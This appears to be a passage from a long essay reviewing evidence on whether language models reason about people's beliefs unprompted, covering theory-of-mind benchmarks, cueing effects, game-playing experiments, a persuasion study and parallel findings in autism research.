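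The stories are not entirely fair, though. Both state that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, then ask where he will "look for" a flower he can already see. Schidelko and Rakoczy attribute children's failures on true-belief controls to the same sort of oddity. De Haan and colleagues report no human scores for their versions, so we don't know how many adults would answer correctly.

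Results from a larger benchmark support the same conclusion. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of Sally-Anne-style stories. OpenAI's o1-preview answered all the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. Kim and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the smaller o3-mini did. At the lowest setting, it scored 62.5% on false beliefs and 65.5% on true ones; at the highest, it scored 99.5% and 28.5%. Its average was 64% both times, so the extra reasoning made it more likely to say that the character was mistaken but no more accurate overall. If the benchmark had contained only false-belief stories, the model's mentalizing would have looked nearly perfect at the highest setting.

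More reasoning did not have this effect on every model, and these models are older than GPT-5. But by Pang and colleagues' standard, the failures suggest that models still respond partly to the story's structure. Claude passed five of the alterations, so models can do more than repeat a script, but they still attribute false beliefs to people who don't hold them. An assistant with that fault would warn Ana about a file she had already checked.

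### What the view concedes

Later models may well pass all of these altered tests. The case for a general capacity would then be strong, but it would still rest on answers to questions about a character. De Haan and colleagues noticed that reasoning models sometimes list what each character knows before answering, without being told to. That is a sensible way to answer a question about what a character thinks, but the question had already cued the model to consider someone's thoughts.

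Strachan and colleagues, whose results are among the best evidence for the capacity, suggest that GPT models may be able to make inferences about mental states but "do not compute these inferences spontaneously to reduce uncertainty". Their evidence that the models don't do so spontaneously is thin, because it comes from GPT-4's caution in answering a direct question, which also cues the inference. Still, anyone who defends the benchmarks by separating capacity from habit can't also treat a high score as evidence of the habit. Work comparing explicit and applied answers has found that models can even report someone's belief correctly and still fail to predict what that person will do.

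A standing instruction to consider what users have and haven't seen would only partly solve the problem. Whoever writes it doesn't know about Ana's report, so when she says "send it", the assistant still has to notice that the instruction applies.

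## The view that the tests do part of the work for the model

An assistant can work out what Ana believes about her report only if it starts to consider her beliefs. Critics of the benchmarks argue that the test question prompts the model to take this first step, called initiation, so a high score is poor evidence of how often a model would take it unprompted.

### What a typical item supplies

A benchmark item based on Ana's case might read: "Ana reads the report on Monday and goes home. On Tuesday, Ben replaces the file. Ana does not see him do it. Which version does Ana think is in the folder?"

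The model still has to make an inference, but the writer of the item has already made several decisions for it. The question is about Ana rather than Ben or the client, and the word "think" makes it clear that her belief matters. The story also includes a sentence about what she did not see, which is the fact the answer depends on. In the original case, the assistant had to work that fact out from two times in a log. Finally, the story contains nothing irrelevant, whereas a real log might have two hundred entries about a dozen people, and most of what those people don't know doesn't matter.

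Applied questions, such as those that ask the model to predict behaviour, remove some of this help, and scores can fall steeply as a result. On the SimpleToM benchmark, Saxena and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, identified 99.4% of mental states but predicted only 28.9% of the resulting behaviour.

Changing a single verb in a test passage can affect a model's answer. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) used short Sally-Anne style passages ending with a phrase like "Sean thinks that the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". After "thinks", GPT-3 leaned towards the place where the book had started. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 192 of these passages. For the largest OLMo 2 model, "thinks" raised accuracy on false-belief passages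 from 83% to 98%, which seems to fit the critics' view that such a word gets the model to consider the character's mind. But it also cut accuracy on true-belief passages from 75% to 35%.

Adding "thinks" made the model worse at telling the two kinds of passage apart, when it should have made it better if the word only led the model to consider what the character had seen. Without the word, the model chose the starting location in 83% of false-belief passages and 25% of true-belief ones, a difference of 58 points. With it, the figures were 98% and 65%, a difference of 33 points. The results for a smaller version of OLMo 2, with 7 billion parameters, are closer to what the critics would expect. After "goes to get", that version nearly always gave the object's real location, whatever the character had seen, and "thinks" widened the difference from 4 points to 25.

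The likely explanation is that people tend to say "John thinks the book is in the box" when they are unsure or know that it isn't there, and otherwise say that he knows it. The verb "thinks" therefore suggests that John is wrong. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 models with 613 people and found that the people also attributed false beliefs more often after "thinks". The size of the effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the models.

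Kouwenhoven and colleagues also showed that the verb's effect can be reproduced by changing the model's internal activity directly. They measured how the activity of the instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 differed between passages with and without "thinks", then added that difference as the model processed passages without the word. Accuracy rose on the false-belief passages and fell on the true-belief ones. The study tested small models on sentence completion, and the strongest current models may be less sensitive to the verb. However, training for reasoning made the models in this sample more sensitive to it.

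So the wording of an item can both prompt the model to reason about a character and suggest the answer, which is more than the critics allege.

### The lesson from psychology

Gurney and colleagues think the false-belief test has had this problem from the beginning. When an experimenter asks where Sally will look for her marble, the child can infer from the question which part of the skit matters and what sort of answer the experimenter wants. They compare this with research on memory, in which people recall more words from a list when given a word they learned alongside each one. The psychologist Endel Tulving argued that some memories that seem lost are still stored and lack only a cue. Testing memory only with cues would overestimate how much people remember in daily life, while never using cues would underestimate how much they have stored.

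Gurney and colleagues also fear that AI researchers are repeating a mistake from research on autism. For years, psychologists relied on explicit questions to decide whether autistic people had theory of mind. Gurney and colleagues argue that this led to wrong conclusions, which psychologists corrected only when they began to test for spontaneous theory of mind.

Their account of the history is confusing because it suggests that the newer tests revealed an ability that the questions had missed. The study they cite, by Senju and colleagues, found nearly the opposite. Its autistic adults passed when asked about the belief but showed no sign of tracking it when not asked, which is the pattern the critics of the benchmarks need for their argument. But explicit questions can also hide an ability. Children with better self-control do better on false-belief tests, perhaps because a child who knows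 what Sally believes may still blurt out where the marble is. A question can therefore make someone look more or less capable than they are, and finding out which requires an uncued version of the same task.

### Whether to mentalize, and how deeply

Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) set out the criticism most precisely in *Mind Your Theory*. They divide any theory-of-mind task into two steps. The solver first decides whether to mentalize and, if so, how deeply, and then infers the right answer at that depth. Working out what Ana thinks takes one level, and working out what Ana thinks Ben thinks takes two. In their notation, X is the problem, Y is the answer and DoM(k) is mentalizing to depth k. The solver uses X to choose k, then works out P(Y | do(DoM(k)), X), the probability of each answer given the problem and the chosen depth. The "do" means that the solver sets the depth rather than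 observes it.

The first step is a real decision because more mentalizing is not always better. It takes people time and effort, and someone who looks for hidden motives in a cooperative partner may find hostility that isn't there. An assistant that considered Ana's beliefs at every request would presumably give her too many warnings.

Wagner and colleagues argue that the benchmarks leave only the second step to the model, and they support this with a small experiment using 100 questions from each of two difficult benchmarks. HiToM has Sally-Anne-style stories with up to four nested beliefs, and FANToM has conversations that characters join and leave. They asked models how many levels of mentalizing each question required, rather than asking for its answer. GPT-4o was right on 92% of the HiToM questions, and on all of them when it could reason first. On FANToM it scored 86% without reasoning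 first and 92% with it. Its scores were identical whether or not it had seen the story, so it could identify the level from the question alone. Published scores for answering the questions were much lower, at 59% for GPT-4 on HiToM and no more than about 50% for GPT-4-class models on FANToM.

This shows that the depth is easy to read off the question, as the critics say, but leaves open whether models would have trouble choosing the depth without that clue. The instructions explained that "What day does John think it is today?" needs one level, so a model could do well by counting verbs of thinking. They also told the models to ignore beliefs that a question merely implies, which leaves out the classic question of where Sally will look. An experiment on initiation would have to remove the clue and see whether performance drops.

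### A formula for initiation

How large a drop to expect depends on how often the model starts to mentalize unasked, and on what happens when it doesn't. Let i be the chance that it initiates, a its accuracy once it is mentalizing, and r its accuracy when it answers or acts without mentalizing. Then

uncued accuracy = i·a + (1 − i)·r

The first term covers the times when the model considers the other person's mind, and the second covers the rest. Without a cue, a model with a = 0.95 and r = 0.05 that initiates 60% of the time (i = 0.6) would score 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, or 59%. When a question cues it, i is 1 and it scores 95%, which is the only score the benchmark would report.

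In this example r is low because the test involves a false belief. A model that never considers what Ana has seen will go by the facts in the folder and simply send the file, which is wrong. In the true-belief control, where Ana has reopened the file, simply sending it is right, so r is close to 1. With r = 1, the same model would score 0.57 + 0.40 = 97% on the uncued control, slightly better than when cued. This gives a way to recognize a failure of initiation, which should lower scores where the belief and the facts differ but not on the controls. A careless or confused model should do worse on both.

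The formula can also be turned round to estimate initiation from test scores:

i = (uncued accuracy − r) / (a − r)

The estimate depends heavily on r. Suppose the assistant often warns people about recently changed files regardless of who has seen them, and so would get 30% of the false-belief cases right without mentalizing. An uncued score of 59% would imply that it initiates mentalizing about 45% of the time, not 60%.

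This reasoning depends on strong assumptions. One is that the cue always works. If a model sometimes ignores the question's hint and reports the facts, its cued score is already a mixture and understates *a*. Another is that the cue affects only initiation. The OLMo 2 results contradict this for the verb "thinks" in the larger models, so part of the gap between a cued and an uncued score may come from the hint about the answer.

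The formula also assumes that a is the same whether or not anyone asks. A model might initiate mainly in obvious cases, where it would also reason most accurately, so i and a would not be independent. It might also start at the wrong depth, considering what Ana believes when the task depends on what the client thinks she believes, and a single probability of initiating doesn't capture this. Finally, i is specific to a setting as well as a model. A model may detect misunderstandings in conversation but miss them while working through a list of files, so a value measured in one setting may not hold in the other.

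### Games in which nobody asks

Measuring initiation requires a task that rewards mentalizing without mentioning it, and simple games come close. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that calls current theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken", used them to separate two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do or think. They define its error as the distance between the partner's actual actions and the predicted ones, which in their experiments is just the percentage of wrong predictions. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to the partner. They measure it by regret, the reward a player misses over T rounds compared with the best possible response to that partner:

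regret = Σ (best reward in round t − actual reward in round t), summed over t = 1 to T

They argue that we take for granted that a person who can predict what a partner will do will use the prediction. We can't assume this about a language model, which may answer two questions about the same situation through unrelated processes. A later benchmark, *EnactToM* (2026), tests functional theory of mind in agents that act in an environment.

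In their first experiment, the model played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win scored one point, a tie none and a loss minus one. If the partner always plays rock, the best strategy is to notice the pattern and keep playing paper. A player who chooses at random averages one point per round below the best possible score. When the researchers prompted the model for a move, they gave it the rules and all the earlier rounds but didn't ask about the partner. In a separate prompt with the same history, they asked it to predict the partner's next move. They then calculated how far below the best possible score the model would have been if it had always played the best reply to its own prediction.

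| Player | Correct predictions | Points missed per round if it had acted on its predictions | Points actually missed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning algorithm | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

LLaMA-2 70B predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but played no better than chance. One could defend its play because no opponent can exploit the equilibrium strategy in rock, paper, scissors, which is to play each move a third of the time. Riemer and colleagues reply that this strategy protects against the worst possible opponent, and that the actual opponent had played rock dozens of times in a row. Judging a model by how well it responds to its actual opponent seems right for an assistant, which is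 supposed to adapt to the person it is working with.

I would put less weight on the predictions. After forty lines in which the other player chose rock, "rock" is the obvious next word, and a language model can supply it without any notion of what the other player wants or intends. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define both abilities by results and don't require the model to represent a mind. But the high figures in the second column may therefore reflect very little mentalizing, whether cued or spontaneous.

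### Could it just be weak planning?

A model might also predict what its partner will do, consider the prediction while choosing, and still choose badly because it can't work out the best reply. The failure would then come after mentalizing, and the games would provide no evidence about whether the model starts mentalizing unprompted. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the difference between literal and functional theory of mind as one case of a wider "knowing-doing gap" in language models, which fits this explanation.

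Riemer and colleagues' own experiments give it considerable support. They told LLaMA-3 70B its partner's actual next move before it chose its own, so it had nothing left to infer about the partner. In rock, paper, scissors, this cut the points it missed per round from 0.44 to 0.24, still about three times what the simple learning algorithm missed. In Battle of the Sexes, where two players score only if they pick the same option but each prefers a different one, the model missed 1.39 points per round without the information and 1.34 with it. Hardly any of its poor play in that game can have come from failing to think about what the partner would do.

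The model apparently had trouble using the payoff rules. In these runs, the moves in rock, paper, scissors had arbitrary letters for names, so the model couldn't rely on knowing that paper beats rock. When the researchers removed the record of earlier rounds and gave the model only the rules and the partner's next move, it missed 1.28 points per round, worse than random play. They concluded that the models struggle to reason over long histories, but this failure occurred with no history.

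Their third game, the prisoner's dilemma, is a poor test of prediction for another reason. Against a partner that never changes its move, defecting scores higher whether that move is to cooperate or to defect, so the model's best reply doesn't depend on its prediction. The model does need to realize that the partner won't retaliate, but the literal score doesn't measure this.

The DeepSeek model, which was trained in step-by-step reasoning, makes the planning explanation even more plausible. It played rock, paper, scissors slightly better than the learning algorithm, although it predicted its partner's moves much less accurately than the older models did. Better reasoning evidently improved its play without improving its predictions, but the improvement was uneven. Against partners that respond to the model's earlier moves, as in tit for tat, it did very well in Battle of the Sexes but missed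 out on 0.91 points per round in rock, paper, scissors. It missed out on 4.79 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, even though it predicted 89% of its partner's moves in that game.

An earlier experiment is harder to explain by planning. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 played Battle of the Sexes with a partner that alternated between the two options, as people often do to share the benefit. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option. According to Riemer and colleagues, it adapted only when the prompt told it to predict the partner's move before choosing. Since this instruction supplied no new information, GPT-4 must have been able to find the pattern and the right reply but had not done so unasked, as would be expected from a failure of initiation. When Riemer and colleagues tried the same instruction on the open models, it often helped but did not close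 the gap.

### When the model has to find out

A persuasion game called MindGames separates planning from attention to mental states more cleanly. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) had people and models try to persuade a "target" to choose one of three policy proposals. The target was a program that chose rationally, answered questions truthfully and never volunteered information. It lacked four facts about the proposals. Revealing two well-chosen facts would lead it to choose the persuader's proposal, but revealing all four would lead it to choose a different one, so the persuader had to decide which facts to withhold based on the target's information and preferences.

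In one condition the persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of these games and people won 22%. In the other condition the persuader had to ask about them. People won 29%, and o1-preview did no better than chance. General weakness at planning can't explain o1-preview's poor result, since it planned far better than people when it had the information. o1-preview and the other models seldom asked. They asked about everything the target knew and wanted in at most 23% of games, compared with about 40% for people. People asked just as often when the answers were already on the screen, which was pointless in the game but suggests a habit of checking what the other person thinks.

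Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, found the same pattern with the later model o3. They attribute it to difficulty with planning over several steps, because the persuader has to realize what it needs to know, ask for it, judge when it has heard enough and then choose what to reveal. This explanation partly overlaps with the one based on initiation, which means something close to realizing that one needs to know what the other person thinks. One could distinguish them by telling the model to ask about the target's knowledge and preferences first, without telling it what they are. If it then won most games, the missing step was initiation, and if it asked and still lost, its difficulty was in using the answers.

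In the follow-up, o3 also tried to persuade human targets and did better than human persuaders. Moore and colleagues suggest that people respond to rhetoric, which works even if the persuader doesn't know what a particular listener believes. In the formula, r was high. Success in ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence of mentalizing, even when nobody has prompted the model to mentalize.

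The critics have good evidence that the benchmarks' questions leave very little of the first step to the model. Their evidence that models fail at this step without prompting is weaker. It comes mainly from older models (GPT-4, o1-preview and o3) and from games in which other causes of failure are hard to rule out. Ana's report would be a fairer test in one respect, because it requires almost no planning. Once an assistant realizes that she is thinking of Monday's version, it only has to tell her about Tuesday's.

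## The view that spontaneity is the wrong thing to test

A test based on Ana's report is worth building only if it matters that nobody asks about her, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Some researchers care mainly about how a model arrives at an answer, and leaving out the question doesn't reveal that. Adults often overlook what a partner can see, so expecting a model to mentalize unprompted may be asking more of it than we ask of each other. The idea also comes from theories of human minds, which may not fit a neural network. Most of the researchers behind these points don't object to uncued tests, so the sceptical view goes further than they do.

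### Same answers or same computation

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue that much of the disagreement about language models arises because "having" theory of mind can mean either giving the answers people give or computing them the way people do. They describe mentalizing as a function f that takes someone's observed actions, A, and returns the mental states behind them, M, so that f(A) = M. A model has its own function, f′, which returns M′. The first meaning, behaviour-matching, requires only that M′ = M. The second, computation-matching, requires that f′ = f, which is stricter because different functions can agree on every item in a test.

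They compare this to multiplication. A table of products gives correct answers without multiplying anything, and if someone adds an entry each time it fails, its score rises while its method stays the same. They worry that companies raise their models' scores in a similar way, by training the models on published failures. They also describe a robot tested for self-recognition by whether it touches a red dot on its forehead when it faces a mirror. An engineer could make it pass by programming it to raise its arm whenever it detects red.

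Hu, Sosa and Ullman prefer computation-matching. Under behaviour-matching, an uncued test is one more behaviour to compare. For Ana's report, a tester would give people the same log and the same request, and a model would pass if it warned Ana about as often as they did, even if they seldom did. Under computation-matching, an uncued test shows little about whether a model meets the standard. An assistant could pass the test by using the shortcut about seeing and knowing, without representing what Ana believes. A model that worked out beliefs exactly as people do, but only on request, would fail the test even though it met the standard.

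So an uncued pass doesn't prove that a model has theory of mind. The cue still matters, because f describes only what happens after mentalizing begins. In the formula for uncued accuracy, a better f raises a, the model's accuracy when it mentalizes, but doesn't necessarily change i, the chance that it starts mentalizing.

Starting to mentalize without being prompted is arguably also part of the human computation. Hu, Sosa and Ullman cite a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which viewers attributed goals and even emotions to simple moving shapes, a tendency that is hard to suppress. A model that fully matched people would share it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman want socially capable systems to mentalize spontaneously, and suggest giving them a general bias towards information about agents.

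Their preferred standard is also hard to apply. Psychologists disagree about what f is in people. It might be a theory of how mental states cause actions, run in reverse; a simulation that uses one's own decision-making; or a direct association between visible features and mental states. Hu, Sosa and Ullman acknowledge that it is unclear what would make a network's activity "the same" as any of these descriptions.

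### Testing GPT-4o for a theory

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested the computation GPT-4o uses without first settling which computation people use. They argue that theory of mind requires a single causal model, humanlike or not, of how mental states produce actions. This causal model should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically (coherence), apply equally to situations that differ only superficially (abstractness), and predict actions in a way that agrees with its inferences about mental states (consistency).

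The researchers tested coherence by describing a man, Jason, who stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires, asked which container Jason would open, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket". Its answers agreed best with a rule-based program that took beliefs, desires and distance into account. That is some evidence of coherence, but the task is easy. The program chooses the box 85% of the time, because Jason has a reason to walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes.

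To test abstractness, the researchers moved the problem to a film festival. Genres replace fruits, and waiting replaces walking, with one film starting in 5 minutes and another in 90. Every case in one setting has a counterpart in the other, so a model with a general theory should treat them alike. GPT-4o's predictions about actions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48, where 1 would mean that one set perfectly predicted the other. When the researchers told the model what the character did and asked it to infer the missing mental states, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 when it had to infer both together.

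Their stricter measure of consistency uses Bayes' rule. If m is the mental state to be inferred, a the action and n the character's other mental states, then

P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) · P(m)

An action is evidence for a belief to the extent that someone with that belief would be likely to act that way. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that Jason, who dislikes oranges, will cross the room only if he thinks the box contains only oranges. If it then learns that he crossed the room, it should infer that he believed this. The researchers calculated which inferences followed from GPT-4o's predictions and compared them with the inferences it made.

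The researchers also used a more lenient measure that doesn't depend on the model following Bayes' rule. They put each inferred mental state back into the prediction task and checked whether GPT-4o predicted the action it had been explaining. Several mental states can explain the same action, so this should be easy for any model with a causal theory. GPT-4o fell short of ceiling on both measures in both settings.

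Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are "unrelated". This is too strong, since a model can miss a perfect score and still be fairly consistent. They deliberately avoided using people as the benchmark, so we don't know how close to perfect an adult would come. The two settings also may not be equivalent. Waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps for an apple, so someone with a good theory of mind might answer differently. GPT-4o is also several generations old. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to do no better, but they tested only this one, and many newer models reason at length before answering.

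All their questions were cued, since GPT-4o had to say what the character would do, believed or wanted. By their standard, a model can fail with or without a cue. An assistant doesn't need a unified theory of mind to help Ana, so spontaneity can be worth testing even if, as a sceptic might object, the model has no such theory to use. The assistant might reason well about who has read which file and badly about film festivals, and its users would still want to know whether it applied the narrow skill unasked. If skills transfer as poorly as GPT-4o's did, that is a reason to test a model on the work it will do.

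### Adults who overlook what a partner can see

Another objection is that people don't mentalize constantly either. The best-known evidence comes from the director task, which Keysar, Barr and colleagues gave to 20 adults in *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000). The participant and a "director" sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves, with some slots blocked on the director's side. The participant can see three candles, but the director can't see the smallest because it is in a blocked slot. When the director asks for "the small candle", he must mean the smaller of the two he can see.

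Participants reached for the hidden object in 23% of such trials, and usually went on to move it. They never did so when the hidden object was an irrelevant item, such as a toy monkey. In a second experiment, 40 adults put the objects in the blocked slots themselves, and still reached for the wrong one 20% of the time. *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003) concluded that adults "do not reliably use" their theory of mind to interpret what others do. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) reports that participants in that 2003 study tried to move the hidden object in 30% of cases, and that 71% of them did so at least once in four opportunities.

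Hawkins and Goodman argue that the participants' errors were understandable. The director was working for the experimenters and read from a script, and a real speaker who knew that some objects were out of sight would have been more specific. In *The division of labor in communication*, Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018) ran a larger online version with 116 pairs, comparing scripted directors with directors who chose their own words. Listeners moved the hidden object in 51% of critical trials with a script and 20% without one. Across both conditions, the error rate fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. They argue that each partner adjusts their effort to make up for what the other seems not to be doing.

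Listeners could have made fewer errors with the unscripted directors without thinking harder about them, because a description like "cassette tape" rules out a hidden roll of sticky tape whether or not the listener considers what the director can see. The better evidence of spontaneous mentalizing comes from the directors, who gave more detail without being told to, although they couldn't know what was hidden. Even this might be a general habit of being more careful when part of a display is covered.

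Some computational accounts treat selective mentalizing as sensible. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019) modelled people finding their way through mazes. A program that used simple models of a person's mind, and switched when the current one stopped working, predicted the person's moves better and with less computation than a program that considered every possible mental state. In *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026), mentalizing runs only when a separate process triggers it, for instance because two people have different information.

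But an uncued test requires the assistant to notice when someone's beliefs matter, not to mentalize constantly, and a selective system depends on noticing this. Ana's information differs from what is in the log, which is the kind of trigger that Gurney and Marsella describe. They take the decision to start mentalizing as given, so their theory doesn't explain how that decision is made.

The human errors also support the distinction between having an ability and using it. Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020), in *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, told 68 students which objects the director couldn't see and asked them to consider her perspective. One group also heard a worked example explaining that if she asked for the short torch, she must mean the middle one, because the shortest was hidden from her. Students chose the hidden object 55.8% of the time without the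 example and 5.5% of the time with it.

This result also complicates the critics' case. Both groups had been told to consider the director's perspective. Even with that cue, more than half of the answers were wrong without the example. Wang and colleagues think the students knew what she could see but didn't work out what that implied about her request. In a second experiment, explaining which object she must mean reduced errors, while a warning about the tempting object had no reliable effect. A general instruction to think about users might similarly fail to help an assistant, so a cued score may not show everything a model can do.

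### Two systems in people, one network

The most theoretical objection starts from a puzzle about human development. Infants of 15 months look longer, as if surprised, when someone reaches for an object in a place she couldn't know about, but children can't say where such a person will look until they are about four. Adults seem to follow each other's thoughts effortlessly in conversation, yet a second task that occupies working memory can disrupt their reasoning about beliefs. Apperly and Butterfill, in *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-Like States?*, propose that people have a fast, inflexible system from infancy and later develop a slower, more flexible one.

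Apperly and Butterfill draw an analogy with numbers. Fourteen-month-olds who see three objects go into a box tend to search it three times, but if they see four go in, they tend to search only once. Adults keep this quick sense of small numbers alongside the ability to count, which takes years to learn. Such a limit helps show which system is at work. For beliefs, Apperly and Butterfill expect the fast system to track where someone thinks an object is, but not how it appears to her, such as whether she sees an ambiguous drawing as a duck or a rabbit. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) describes a system that could pass many false-belief tasks without representing beliefs as such.

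If "spontaneous" means that the fast system is at work, the word may not apply to language models. A standard model puts every token (a word or part of a word) through the same layers, whether or not the text mentions a belief. Nobody designed a separate fast route for mentalizing, and the model has no obvious equivalent of a busy working memory. Writing out its reasoning gives it more computation, but only by repeating the same process for more tokens. Psychologists also still dispute whether people have the fast system, partly because some of the supporting findings have been hard to replicate.

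These arguments count against applying the human mechanism to models, but an uncued test doesn't depend on that mechanism, because "uncued" describes the task, not how the model processes it. A network can also behave differently with and without a cue while using the same layers, because different text produces different activity in them, as the verb "thinks" did in OLMo 2.

When Apperly and Butterfill discuss animals, they count "an ability to deal with tasks in which belief matters" as belief reasoning and leave open what the animal represents. Scrub-jays qualify because, when alone, they prefer to retrieve food that a rival watched them hide. Researchers cannot ask a jay what its rival believes, so all the evidence is uncued.

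Their method of looking for limits could also work for models. Suppose Ana opened the new version on Wednesday under the name "draft 7" and didn't realize it was the final report. An assistant that only tracks who has opened which file would conclude that she knows about the change, while one that considers how the file appeared to her would recognize that she may not. Both assistants could pass the original test and its control, so a case like this would help show which computation an assistant uses, without requiring that computation to be humanlike.

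Defining the cue by the task requires care with written tasks. Hu, Sosa and Ullman observe that readers expect a writer to mention things for a reason, so a written description draws attention to details that someone watching the scene could ignore. One published test item introduces a wrong label with the word "confusingly", which hints, before any question appears, that a character will be mistaken. The sentence "Ana does not see him do it" would be a cue for the same reason, even in a story that ends without a question. A computer's log contains fewer such hints, because it records every opening and replacement whether or not anyone's beliefs depend on it.

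## Clinical evidence that people can pass when asked and fail when not asked

A silent film, like a log, can show who saw what without drawing attention to it. Atsushi Senju and three colleagues used one in the 2009 study that Gurney and colleagues cite. They tested adults with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis and now considered part of autism, and found that these adults followed someone's belief only when asked about it. Later work has made this finding look less certain, for reasons that also matter to anyone planning a similar comparison with a language model.

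### The film with two windows

The study had 19 participants with Asperger syndrome and 17 without, of similar age and with average IQs of about 115. Everyone in the Asperger group passed the two standard false-belief tests, including Sally-Anne. The Asperger group averaged 13.2 points and the others 13.6 on the harder Strange Stories, which ask people to explain a character's behaviour or feelings.

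In the film, an actor sits behind a panel with two windows, and a box stands in front of each. A puppet puts a ball in one of the boxes. Both windows light up, a chime sounds, and the actor reaches through the window above that box to get the ball. After a few such scenes, viewers tend to look at the correct window before she reaches. In the test scene, she sees the puppet put the ball in the first box and then looks away. The puppet moves the ball to the second box and then removes it. She turns back and the windows light up. She should still believe that the ball is in the first box, so a viewer who is tracking her belief should look at the window above that box. Neither box now contains the ball, so viewers don't have to resist looking at its real location.

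The researchers turned each person's gaze into a looking-bias score:

looking bias = (time on the window that fits her belief − time on the other window) / (time on both windows)

A score of 1 means the participant looked only at the window that fits her belief, −1 means only at the other one, and 0 means equally at both. The comparison group averaged 0.42, so of the time they spent looking at either window, 71% was on the correct one. The Asperger group averaged −0.001, an almost even split.

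The article gives a p-value of 0.003 for the difference between the groups. This must be a misprint, probably for 0.03, because the reported test statistic, F(1,32) = 4.93, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.034. Thirteen of the 17 comparison adults looked first at the correct window, as did eight of the 19 with Asperger syndrome. The article gives p = 0.30 for this difference, which is too high, since those counts give about 0.05. The corrected values are closer to each other than the printed ones, and both indicate a difference that a sample of 36 could only just detect.

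Each person also saw only one test scene, so a single stray glance could change someone's result. The Asperger group spent less time looking at the actor's face, 1.9 seconds compared with 3.1, which might have made them less likely to notice what she saw. But within each group, time spent looking at her face was not significantly related to looking bias.

### Compensation

Senju and colleagues proposed that autistic adults pass the spoken tests through compensatory learning, meaning that over the years they have learned to work out in words what other people can do without deliberate reasoning. When asked where Sally will look for her marble, such a person might reason that Sally left it in the basket, that she wasn't there when Anne moved it, and that people look for things where they left them. The question prompts this reasoning and shows what to reason about. The film does neither, and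 it allows only a few seconds. In the formula for uncued accuracy, a person who compensates this way would have a high *a* (accuracy once mentalizing) and a low *i* (the chance of starting to mentalize).

Some evidence from children fits this proposal. Ellis, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children with Cornelia de Lange*, gave 22 autistic and 34 non-autistic children three false-belief tasks with questions and a version of the film without questions. In both groups, children with larger vocabularies did better on the questions, but vocabulary was unrelated to their looking bias, as one would expect if autistic children answer the questions by reasoning in words. However, the link with vocabulary was at least as strong in the non-autistic children (a rank correlation of 0.49, against 0.36 in the autistic children), so it may only mean that good language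 helps anyone answer a spoken question.

The autistic children in this study also did worse than the neurotypical children on the questions, so as a group they did not pass when asked. Ellis and colleagues suggest that many had not yet learned to compensate.

These tasks alone could hardly refute the compensation account, because a supporter can attribute an autistic adult's correct answer to compensation and treat the same person's eye movements as the true measure of ability. But a neurotypical adult may well use the same verbal reasoning when asked about Sally, and nobody calls that compensation. Supporters need independent evidence that the two groups reach the same answer in different ways. One possible sign would be slower answers from autistic adults, which a more recent study recorded.

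### Adding a true-belief control

The 2009 test scene had no true-belief control, so the autistic adults' even split between the windows could mean that they did not follow the actor's belief or that they were less inclined to look ahead at all. In *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2024) added the control and showed each of 32 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults eight scenes of each kind instead of one. They told participants only to watch carefully, because questions about the videos would follow.

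The groups again did about equally well when asked, scoring 13.3 and 13.6 out of 16 on the Strange Stories. The autistic adults took an average of 28.9 seconds to read a story and start answering, and the others took 27.0, a difference easily explained by chance. If the autistic adults were using a more laborious kind of reasoning, it did not noticeably slow them down, although long practice might have made them quick.

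In the main false-belief scene, the puppet takes the object out of its box and removes it while the actor is facing away. In the matched control she also faces away, but the puppet puts the object back in the same box, so her belief is still true. These were the average looking biases:

| | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic adults | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Autistic adults | 0.07 | 0.14 |
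| Difference between the groups | 0.12 | 0.18 |

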